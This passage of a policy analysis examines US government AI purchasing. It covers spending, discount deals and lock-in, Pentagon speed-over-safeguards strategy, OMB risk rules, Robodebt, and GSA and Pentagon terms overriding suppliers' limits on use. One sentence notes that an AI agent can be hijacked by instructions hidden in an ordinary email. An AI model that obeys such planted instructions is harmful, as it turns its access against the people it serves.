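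China publishes no comparable total. Table.Media's *Sinolytics Radar* reports that Chinese state-owned companies launched 931 AI purchasing projects in 2024, up from 92 in 2023. The 551 projects with a published value totalled 3.22 billion yuan, about $440 million. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards for China's armed forces from 2023 and 2024. That is more than twice the Pentagon's 1,319 in a somewhat longer period, but the comparison means little without contract values.

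Chinese state purchasing may matter most for chips. *Chinese Chipmakers Win Big* (Peng, 2025) reports that two state-owned companies, China Unicom and the bank ICBC, put out server tenders worth about $1.5 billion in October 2025, and that most of the contracts went to domestic suppliers. The orders include general-purpose servers, so they aren't all AI spending. But they give Chinese chipmakers a large market while their products are catching up with Nvidia's. American model developers don't need that kind of help.

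### Public and private demand

Federal agencies obligated about $2.9 billion a year for AI in the latest period Brookings covered. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion between July and September 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $68 billion a year, and annual federal obligations for AI would equal about 4 percent of its revenue.

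The ratio is good evidence that federal agencies are not the main customers for frontier AI. Even if they had spent all of this money on Claude, other buyers would have outspent them by more than twenty to one.

The ratio is a bad estimate of the government's share of the market. The federal average goes back to 2023, while Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold in a year. If we use the third quarter of 2025 instead, when Anthropic had revenue of $1.4 billion, the ratio is about 50 percent. Federal buying has probably also grown since March 2026. Agencies spend their AI money on engineers, servers and consultants as well as models, so most of it would not have gone to a company like Anthropic.

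Anthropic's executives gave a more direct figure in March 2026, when the company sued over its exclusion from Pentagon work. They had expected public-sector business worth more than $500 million a year in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Nolan's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so governments would have supplied less than 2 percent of it. But the executives expected public-sector business to grow to several billion dollars within five years.

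### How purchases could speed up developers

Even a small customer can affect the pace of research if its money is unusually reliable or it offers something other customers can't.

Firms invest more readily when they know that someone will buy the result. American military and space programmes gave early makers of integrated circuits that assurance, but they bought nearly all of the industry's first output. Today's AI deals guarantee very little revenue. The $200 million figures for the Pentagon's deals are maximums, and the new ChatGPT agreement doesn't require agencies to use any minimum amount. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that the company would immediately lose more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Pentagon business. By comparison, Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were about $190 million a day.

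Reliable government orders matter more to companies whose products have few other buyers, such as makers of military drones. In the Brookings study, 87 percent of suppliers had only one or two contracts, and a single contract can decide whether a small firm survives. Government purchases could therefore speed up specialised military AI considerably but have almost no effect on general-purpose models.

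Developers also learn from customers, who find faults and bring them unfamiliar problems. CDAO said one aim of the 2025 agreements was to help the companies understand national security needs. There is some sign that this works. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement to Axios that Claude was the first model of its kind on classified networks. A month later, insiders quoted in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) called Claude vastly better for warfare than its competitors and thought they could need months to come close. Experience on those networks may explain part of the difference, but Claude may also have been the better model already. In either case, lessons from military planning mostly improve military products. Contract terms that protect government data may limit the learning further, because a supplier can't train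 on material it isn't allowed to keep.

Governments also hold data that no company can buy, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and records of weapons tests. Training on this data might make a model much better at intelligence work. There is little public evidence that this has happened, but much of the evidence would be secret if it had. CDAO's announcement doesn't mention giving the companies data or computing power. A model trained on secret material would normally have to stay on secret networks, so it would benefit the government but not the developer's other customers. Access to government computers is a weaker attraction for the largest developers, which buy enormous amounts of computing power. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure.

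Finally, a government contract may persuade investors that a product works and that its maker has political support. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a rough test of this. In late February 2026 the company was worth $380 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In March the government blacklisted it as a national security risk. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned in court that this could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. By mid-June the company was worth nearly $1 trillion, Fortune reported, although the Commerce Department had just barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models.

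This test has flaws. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and its valuation might have risen even further without the dispute. Rao also had a reason to stress the damage, since the company wanted the court to block the blacklisting. But a blacklisting is a far harsher signal than having no contract. If it didn't stop Anthropic's valuation from more than doubling, an ordinary contract probably adds little to the valuation of a company that size, though one could still matter a lot to an unknown start-up.

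Some private customers did become wary. Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, said that one financial technology firm had halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute, and that more than 100 business customers had asked what it meant for them. The insiders who spoke to Axios expected Anthropic to lose tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years if the blacklisting lasted. Much of the indirect loss would come from defence contractors that had to stop using Claude. These losses are evidence that the state can hurt a developer by driving away other customers, but they do not show that the state's own purchases help one.

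### Faster use without faster research

Purchases do much more to expand the government's own use of AI. Officials can't lawfully build their work around a model that their agency hasn't licensed, and the OneGov deals removed most of the cost and much of the negotiation. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.

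Fewer people than that may be using them. OpenAI, for example, reported just over a million users across federal, state and local government combined. GSA's figure of $1.4 billion in savings covers what agencies paid, not whether they now process claims faster or make fewer mistakes.

Complete uptake by the federal workforce would also do little for national adoption, because federal employees are only about one in fifty American workers. In the armed forces, however, adoption by the state is what countries are competing over, and a purchase that speeds up logistics or intelligence analysis directly changes what the country can do. The third premise is therefore strongest for military adoption, which also accounts for nearly all of the potential contract value. It is weakest for frontier research, which private customers and investors fund almost entirely.

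Extra customers can slow research when computing is scarce, because chips that serve customers can't train new models at the same time. In the third quarter Anthropic blamed an operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing. Government demand is too small to slow research much yet. A state that wants faster research can pay for it directly. Britain, for example, plans an £80 million scheme to buy research and development from domestic AI companies.

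### The price after the discount

Cheap introductory deals may also leave the state dependent on its suppliers. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, argues that a nominal price makes a deal look low-risk while the real costs "arrive later". By the time the discount ends, staff have built their routines around the product and the agency has lost much of its bargaining power. Federal purchasing rules already include warnings against below-cost offers for this reason.

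ProPublica describes a precedent in which Microsoft gave federal agencies free security upgrades. Once the agencies had installed them, switching to a competitor would have been slow and expensive, so they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only aim was to help agencies that foreign hackers were attacking.

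Critics immediately raised similar worries about the one-dollar chatbots. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage helps organisations use AI from various suppliers, filed formal protests claiming that the OpenAI and Anthropic deals broke rules on pricing and security (Washington Technology, *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2025). He had a commercial interest, since his company can't easily compete with a one-dollar price. Edwards (2025) argued in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the deals would make the government reliant on a few companies, and that a breach at one of them could expose sensitive data.

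The first renewals were milder than the Microsoft case. OpenAI now charges half price and requires no minimum spending, and agencies can choose among several competing suppliers. But agencies now pay by usage instead of a flat fee. A hypothetical agency whose ChatGPT use would cost $2 million a year at list price would have paid $1 in the first year and would now pay $1 million. If the discount lapses at the end of 2028, it would pay $2 million for the same use, or $4 million if its use doubled.

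Tillipman accepts that the deals may not technically tie agencies to one product, but she thinks habit is enough to keep them there, because most people find switching too much trouble. Cancelling a licence may not end the dependence either, because staff may keep using the tool without approval. In a Thomson Reuters survey from the summer of 2026, 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved.

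Dependence on one supplier is a problem for the race argument even on its own terms, because an agency that can't easily leave its supplier will be slower to adopt a better model from another company. A deal that speeds up adoption this year can therefore slow it later. The Pentagon faced a version of this problem in February 2026, when it threatened to drop Claude and a senior official admitted to Axios that competing models "are just behind".

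Tillipman advises agencies to settle the price after the discount ends, and the right to leave, before staff come to rely on the product. The cheap offers for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity run out in February and March 2027, so agencies have about three months left to do this.

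## What slows government adoption of AI, and how much of it is safeguards

The race argument's fourth premise is that safeguards cause significant delays. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, made this premise part of policy on 9 January 2026, when he sent the Pentagon's leaders an AI strategy. The strategy lists the obstacles to faster use of AI and gives a new board the power to remove many of them.

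### The Pentagon's wartime approach

Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk, and the sentence can mean two things. He may have meant only that the armed forces shouldn't wait for a perfectly aligned model, and hardly anyone would disagree, because every current model is imperfectly aligned. Or he may have meant that delay is always worse than a flaw in alignment, which is the extreme version of premise 5, in which no reduction in risk is worth any lost time.

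His list of "blockers" covers data sharing, authorisations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and any other policy that hinders rapid experimentation. Only some of these are safeguards, since a certification test might protect people from a faulty model but a slow hiring process does not.

Hegseth ordered the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute, and it escalates other obstacles for immediate resolution. It can't waive Congress's requirement that major weapons go through operational testing before full production. But much of the Pentagon's guidance on AI is departmental policy, which the board can waive, including Directive 3000.09 on the testing and review of autonomous weapons. Hegseth didn't require the board to assess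 the risk in writing before waiving a rule, or to publish its waivers.

He ordered that "any lawful use" be written into AI contracts and set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A check that takes longer than 30 days would make deployment miss that target, unless testers get the model before the public does.

The best argument for the strategy is that delay doesn't necessarily make military AI safer. Newer models tend to be more reliable as well as more capable, so a year of approvals can leave soldiers with a worse model than they could have had. Hegseth also wants units to try AI in the field, report back within days and get quick updates, which may uncover faults that a laboratory test would miss. Michael defended the strategy in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* by saying that "speed defines victory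 in the AI era". Planners for warships and Marine units have since made the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. They propose an "AI War Council" that would approve wartime changes to data-sharing and deployment rules in advance, which would at least give officials time to consider the changes before a crisis.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than whether the technology works. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But he wanted monthly reports on speed and asked for no count of errors or accidents. A project leader who fields a faulty system quickly may therefore look better, at first, than one who stops to fix it.

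The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that adopting AI too quickly without safeguards could expose weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. It recommends testing military AI continuously against standard tasks. Continuous testing would fit Hegseth's plan for frequent updates much better than one long test before launch, which suggests that there are options besides slow testing and no testing.

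### What holds agencies up

Auditors have asked civilian and military agencies which obstacles they face in adopting AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the difficulties that officials at 12 agencies described with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The last column of the table shows which of these obstacles count as safeguards here.

| Obstacle | Agencies reporting it, out of 12 | Is it a safeguard? |
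|---|---|---|
| Complying with existing federal policy | 10 | Partly |
| Getting enough computing and other technical resources | 8 | No |
| Finding the money | 7 | No |
| Hiring and training staff | 6 | No |
| Keeping rules on appropriate use up to date | 6 | Yes |
| Biased or false outputs | 5 | No, a fault in the product |
| Data security rules that may block some research | 5 | Yes |
| Waiting for security approval of cloud services | 3 | Yes |

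The top row combines privacy and cybersecurity rules, which are safeguards, with rules on buying technology, which mostly aren't, so it supports premise 4 less than it seems to. The table also shows only how many agencies mention each obstacle, not how long it delays them. An obstacle that ten agencies mention could delay each of them by a week, while one that three mention could delay each by a year.

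Some officials have estimated the delay, and the longest estimate is for purchasing. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO in its 2026 review that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that the approval process can take up to a year. Avoiding a new contract can mean giving up a safeguard. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract because it would have missed its deadlines with a new one. The existing contract's terms didn't let officials require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase.

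Budgeting also slows adoption. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess which AI they will want. The Pentagon also receives separate money from Congress for research, procurement and maintenance, while an AI supplier does all three at once because it keeps improving the software as people use it. According to Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), this mismatch routinely delays purchases by months and sometimes prevents them. The brief, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, recommends that Congress let the Pentagon buy AI from a single fund, as a pilot scheme has allowed for software since 2019.

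Agencies also lack people who understand what they are buying. Mahmood notes that ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000. The government has made this shortage worse. Brookings counted only 160 ads for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, and recent recruits, including AI specialists, were the easiest to dismiss in that year's staff cuts.

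Classified work needs secure computers, which are scarce. In 2025 the military command for the Middle East acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for its classified network. Its chief data officer called this a huge amount of computing power and knew of nothing comparable on the Pentagon's classified networks. Commercial data centres were installing such chips by the tens of thousands. The White House seems to agree that the shortage is a problem. Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that it told the Pentagon to buy models from several suppliers faster and to draw up a plan for secure computing.

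Agencies also often complain about data. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found that the energy, homeland security and transportation departments all named data and computer infrastructure as barriers in their 2025 plans for complying with White House AI policy. The transportation department blamed "structural impediments to execution", including computing tools, unprepared data, and its own security and compliance processes.

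Among the safeguards, security approval is the best-documented source of delay. A cloud service usually needs approval under FedRAMP, a government-wide security programme, before an agency can use it. The Department of Energy complained two years in a row that its staff couldn't get the latest AI tools because the services were waiting for this approval. Part of the problem is that regulators designed the process for software that rarely changed. An agency's own authorisation also relies on an assessment at a single point in time, and a major change usually requires a new one, but AI suppliers update their models constantly. FedRAMP's managers are now trying to speed up approvals, partly by dropping the rule that a supplier must first find an agency to sponsor it. That rule delayed approvals without improving security.

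Sometimes a missing safeguard slows adoption. Mahmood reports that some agencies have delayed or abandoned AI agents because nobody has told them how to deploy agents securely. These agents can browse the web, run code and manage files with little supervision, and an attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in an ordinary email. Mahmood wants the government to publish security standards, with stricter ones for sensitive work, so that agencies have the confidence to go ahead.

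There is much less evidence of delay from checks written specifically for AI. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers struggle to combine these checks with the ordinary purchasing rules, and especially to tell when to assess a system's risks. This confusion must cause some delay. But Mahmood, who favours deregulation and much faster adoption, doesn't list the White House's risk rules among the barriers, and he wants Congress to write into law the network of AI officers who enforce them.

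Nobody has measured how much time each of these causes adds. A proper study would follow a sample of AI projects from the first request to daily use and record what each one was waiting for at every stage. The best guess is that purchasing and budgeting cause the most delay, that security approval causes the most of any safeguard, and that AI-specific checks add fairly little. This ranking rests mainly on what officials told auditors and researchers, and officials may find it easier to blame a rule than their own lack of skill.

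A safeguard slows adoption only if the agency is still waiting for it when everything else is ready. Agencies often run several processes at once, so the measured time a safeguard takes could overstate the delay it causes. For example, if an agency needs 12 months to obtain secure computing and can complete a four-month safety test in the meantime, abolishing the test would save four months of work but wouldn't bring the launch forward.

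### The rules for "high-impact" AI

The main AI-specific checks on civilian agencies come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 3 April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to adopt AI faster and cut bureaucracy, but kept much of the Biden administration's approach to risk.

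An agency first has to decide whether a use of AI is "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, their access to services such as housing or credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government assets. It can still be high-impact if a human makes the final decision. Vought lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who stays eligible for benefits. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

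For each high-impact use, the agency must then:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
2. write an impact assessment covering the purpose, data, costs and likely effects, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review;
3. monitor the system for harm and declining performance;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
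6. give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

A named official signs to accept the remaining risk. Agencies had a year to comply, and from 3 April 2026 they were supposed to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements.

The rules leave agencies considerable room to move quickly. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer alone can also waive any of the seven practices for a particular system, after a written risk assessment, if following the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency normally has to publish a summary. These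 conditions are far tighter than those Hegseth placed on the Barrier Removal Board.

Vought's rules don't apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices. The rules therefore do little to restrict the uses for which the race argument is strongest.

### How many uses the rules cover

In April 2026 the budget office published a list of 3,611 AI uses that agencies had reported for 2025. Brookings found that agencies had labelled 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact. Vought's seven practices apply only to high-impact uses, so they can slow adoption of the other 88 percent only through the time agencies spend deciding that the practices don't apply.

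The list overstates how much AI the government uses because it includes plans and abandoned projects. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts only 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or piloted. Estimates of growth also differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the total rose 105 percent in a year, from 1,757, while Brookings reports a 69 percent rise from a higher 2024 total. Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's count went from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The list also omits the Pentagon, which accounts for nearly all the potential value in federal AI contracts.

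Low-risk AI seems to have spread quickly under these rules. A senior budget official said at a FedScoop event that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies gave at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. VA has the most high-impact uses and so the most checks, but it is also among the five agencies with the most AI uses overall. Neither fact rules out that the checks slow adoption, since VA might have moved faster without them.

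Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about their safeguards. This doesn't mean that 85 percent were unsafe, because an agency may have tested a system without recording the test. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) object to the government's handling of the list partly because the public can't tell untested systems from those whose tests weren't recorded.

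After the April deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). VA had filled in the required details for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation had not published updates. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by photographing their faces.

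Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their AI uses. The Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft assistants already deployed at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. These changes may well have been right, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. The harder cases are in law enforcement. Brookings matched the 2024 and 2025 lists and found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, one of which sorts threats reported to FBI field offices.

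In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency said the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies read the phrase differently even within one department. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used it to take systems out of the high-impact category, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on systems that weren't the sole basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover more systems, including some where the AI has little effect on the decision.

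The waivers offer a rough test of premise 4. If the seven practices were seriously obstructing important work, chief AI officers would have good reason to waive them. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. One covered a document-search tool at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and the Department of Energy hadn't even classed the tool as high-impact. The small number of waivers suggests that the practices aren't much of an obstacle, but agencies may also have found it easier to relabel a system or miss the deadline than to ask for a waiver.

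### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Hegseth cut one military safeguard, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, before he wrote the AI strategy. Congress created the office in 1983 to independently assess whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major weapons, examines the results and reports to Congress.

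In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that made it harder to field weapons quickly, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office covers all major weapons, but the cuts came as AI was making them harder to test. A missile's behaviour changes little once its design is settled, but a new version of an AI model can behave differently on tasks that the old version handled well.

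Congress wanted an independent check on weapons because the services that test them also want their programmes to survive. Supporters of the cuts can argue that this adds a second layer of review, and so delay, to the services' own testing, but there is little evidence that testing is the usual cause of delay. In 2011 the office and the Pentagon's acquisition staff studied 67 programmes that had fallen behind, and found that faults in the weapons had delayed far more of them than problems conducting the tests. The office had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning is sensible, because when a test shows that a radar doesn't work, the delay comes from repairing the radar.

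The cuts may not save time. The law still requires the office to report on major weapons before full production, and half as many people now have to do the work. If reports take longer, programmes could wait for the office more often than before.

### When skipping a check saves time

Suppose a check takes *c* months and has a probability *p* of catching a serious fault that would otherwise come to light after launch. Let *L* be the extra months lost by repairing the fault after launch instead of before. If the launch really is waiting for the check, skipping it saves time on average only when

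**c > p × L.**

If a check takes three months and fixing a fault late adds 36 months, skipping the check saves time on average only if the chance of catching such a fault is below one in 12. For a tool that summarises meetings, the added delay may be a few days, because the agency can switch it off. For a system that cuts off people's benefits, it can be years, because the agency has to find everyone it harmed, reverse the decisions and often defend itself in court.

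The formula counts only time, so it leaves out the harm to people from using a faulty system or from delaying one that works. A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed while a good diagnostic tool waits for approval is as badly off as one whom a faulty tool misdiagnoses. Still, a government that cared only about speed would keep any check that passes this test.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of a government losing years because it skipped a check. The welfare agency had long compared the earnings that people on benefits reported every fortnight with the annual income on their tax records. Staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. From 2015 the government automated most of this work, and by late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 notices a week.

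The system reached that speed by averaging a person's annual income over every fortnight in the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would calculate that she had claimed too much and send her a demand for repayment. People in her position then had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

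In 2014, before ministers approved the scheme, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way didn't fit social security law. Officials went ahead without changing the law. The government relied on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued.

A federal judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid that money, cancelled the other debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.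 The commission found that the scheme, which was meant to save billions, had cost hundreds of millions of dollars more than it saved.

If officials had listened to the lawyers, they would have had to change the law or keep staff checking the cases. Even if that had taken two years, the government would have been far better off. The case shows how large *L* can be when a government applies a mistake to hundreds of thousands of people, and that a check is useless if the people in charge can ignore the result. It can't show how often checks prevent disasters, because royal commissions don't investigate the checks that found nothing wrong.

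Robodebt was simple automation, not AI in the modern sense. Vought's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow human-written rules, so an American copy of Robodebt wouldn't count as high-impact however many people it harmed. If an agency used machine learning to make the same decisions, the system would be presumed high-impact under Vought's rules, and the agency would have to test it before launch and offer people a human review.

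## Contract terms that override a supplier's limits on use

The officials behind Robodebt could ignore legal advice because it came from inside the government, but an AI supplier sets its limits from outside. If an agency uses a model in a way the supplier's policy forbids, it breaks its contract and the supplier can cut off access. The agency can prevent this when it buys the model by asking for one term that permits any lawful use and another that puts the contract above the supplier's policies. Once the supplier signs, only the law and the agency's own rules limit what officials may do.

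Suppose a supplier forbids customers to track people without their consent, and an agency wants a list of everyone who visited a certain clinic. Under the supplier's ordinary terms, the agency needs the supplier's permission, clearance under its own rules and a legal right to the data. An "any lawful use" clause removes the need for the supplier's permission, and the agency can rewrite its own rules.

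Permission to use a model for a task doesn't guarantee that the model will do it. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many run classifiers that block others. An agency that wants a forbidden use to work has to control the software itself or get the supplier to promise that the model won't refuse.

### What "lawful" leaves open

A use is lawful if no law forbids it, and legislators wrote many of the relevant laws before anyone could use AI to analyse a whole population. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Data brokers gather similar histories from phone apps and sell them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought such data and didn't think the ruling applied to purchases. It had searched the records of phones in the United States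 five times in two and a half years.

Cost has limited this kind of surveillance at least as much as the law has. If an analyst needs ten minutes to review one day of a person's movements, purchases and public posts, watching a million people would take almost 21,000 analysts working eight hours a day. AI could do much of that work for the price of the computing, and each step would be as lawful as before. American law has no general category of "mass surveillance", so a contract that excludes only unlawful surveillance may still allow mass surveillance.

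The law leaves even more undecided about weapons. No American statute bans a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but they don't explicitly require a person to do it. The Pentagon's main rule on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that they be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require someone to approve each strike. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley within the next hour might satisfy the directive.

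Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can also waive the directive, and a future secretary can replace it. If a contract forbids only what the department's policy forbids, the department can relax the limit without asking the supplier.

### The civilian clause, from March to October

Agencies that buy AI through GSA's catalogue have usually accepted the supplier's limits on use along with its standard licence. On 6 March 2026, GSA proposed to reverse this. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for AI contracts, would have required each supplier to grant an irrevocable licence to use its system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting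 terms set by the supplier.

The ban on refusals would have been hard to apply because many refusals come from a model's training, and GSA added that suppliers wouldn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model that declined a request because of its training would have broken the ban, but its developer wouldn't have had to fix it. GSA probably wanted suppliers to switch off filters and drop contractual restrictions without changing the model itself. The draft also let an agency and a supplier revise the licence for a particular order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power could have restored some of its limits.

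Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the licence as "reflective of the Anthropic dispute", which had come to a head a week earlier. The draft would have affected many companies with no part in that dispute. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance with the whole clause, even though it used the provider's model under click-through terms it couldn't negotiate.

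After industry objected, GSA dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals from the 17 June version of its clause (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the new licence as "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract. The licence covered only the model's commercially available features. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the change in its August comments but still wanted a clearer scope and less paperwork (PSC, 2026).

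The June version was stricter in one respect. In March, GSA had asked suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to meet its "unbiased AI" principles, which require truthful and politically neutral answers. In June, it told them to "ensure" that their models met the principles. Pullin and colleagues warned that this mattered for suppliers with built-in safety policies, and advised contractors to record cases in which a model declined a government request. An agency could no longer object to a refusal as such, but it might have called the refusal biased.

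The current text took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets the agency use a clause before the formal rulemaking that will follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the main changes since June, and the list does not include the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, where previously they had to ensure unbiased answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the result "a significant improvement from prior draft versions". He is unlikely to have said so if GSA had restored the March licence.

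The precedence rule is in all three versions of the clause. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that the clause still overrides any conflicting supplier policies and terms of service. But it has much less to override when the licence is narrow. Suppose a supplier forbids the use of its model to monitor employees, and an agency hires the supplier to summarise documents. The agency can't use the model to monitor its staff, because that lies outside the contract. If the contract itself is for monitoring staff, the clause probably overrides the supplier's policy, so the supplier has to object before it signs. It might also argue that a function it blocks for every customer isn't a commercially available feature.

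Officials can still put pressure on suppliers in other ways. They may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and may now suspend its use "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Anex-Ries as saying that the "reasonable efforts" wording also leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to force a supplier to act. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could justify refusing to work with a company by calling its model's answers ideological.

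GSA's decision to drop the broadest terms is also evidence against the race argument. Agencies kept buying AI afterward, so they evidently didn't need those terms to buy quickly.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeals ruling, describes how the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept terms that would override its limits on use. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept them.

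Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued in a public statement that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he didn't rule out such weapons forever. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally bought data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had not held back the armed forces' use of its models.

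The next day Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it by email on 4 March. On 6 March, the day GSA published its first draft clause, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which made 2 September the deadline.

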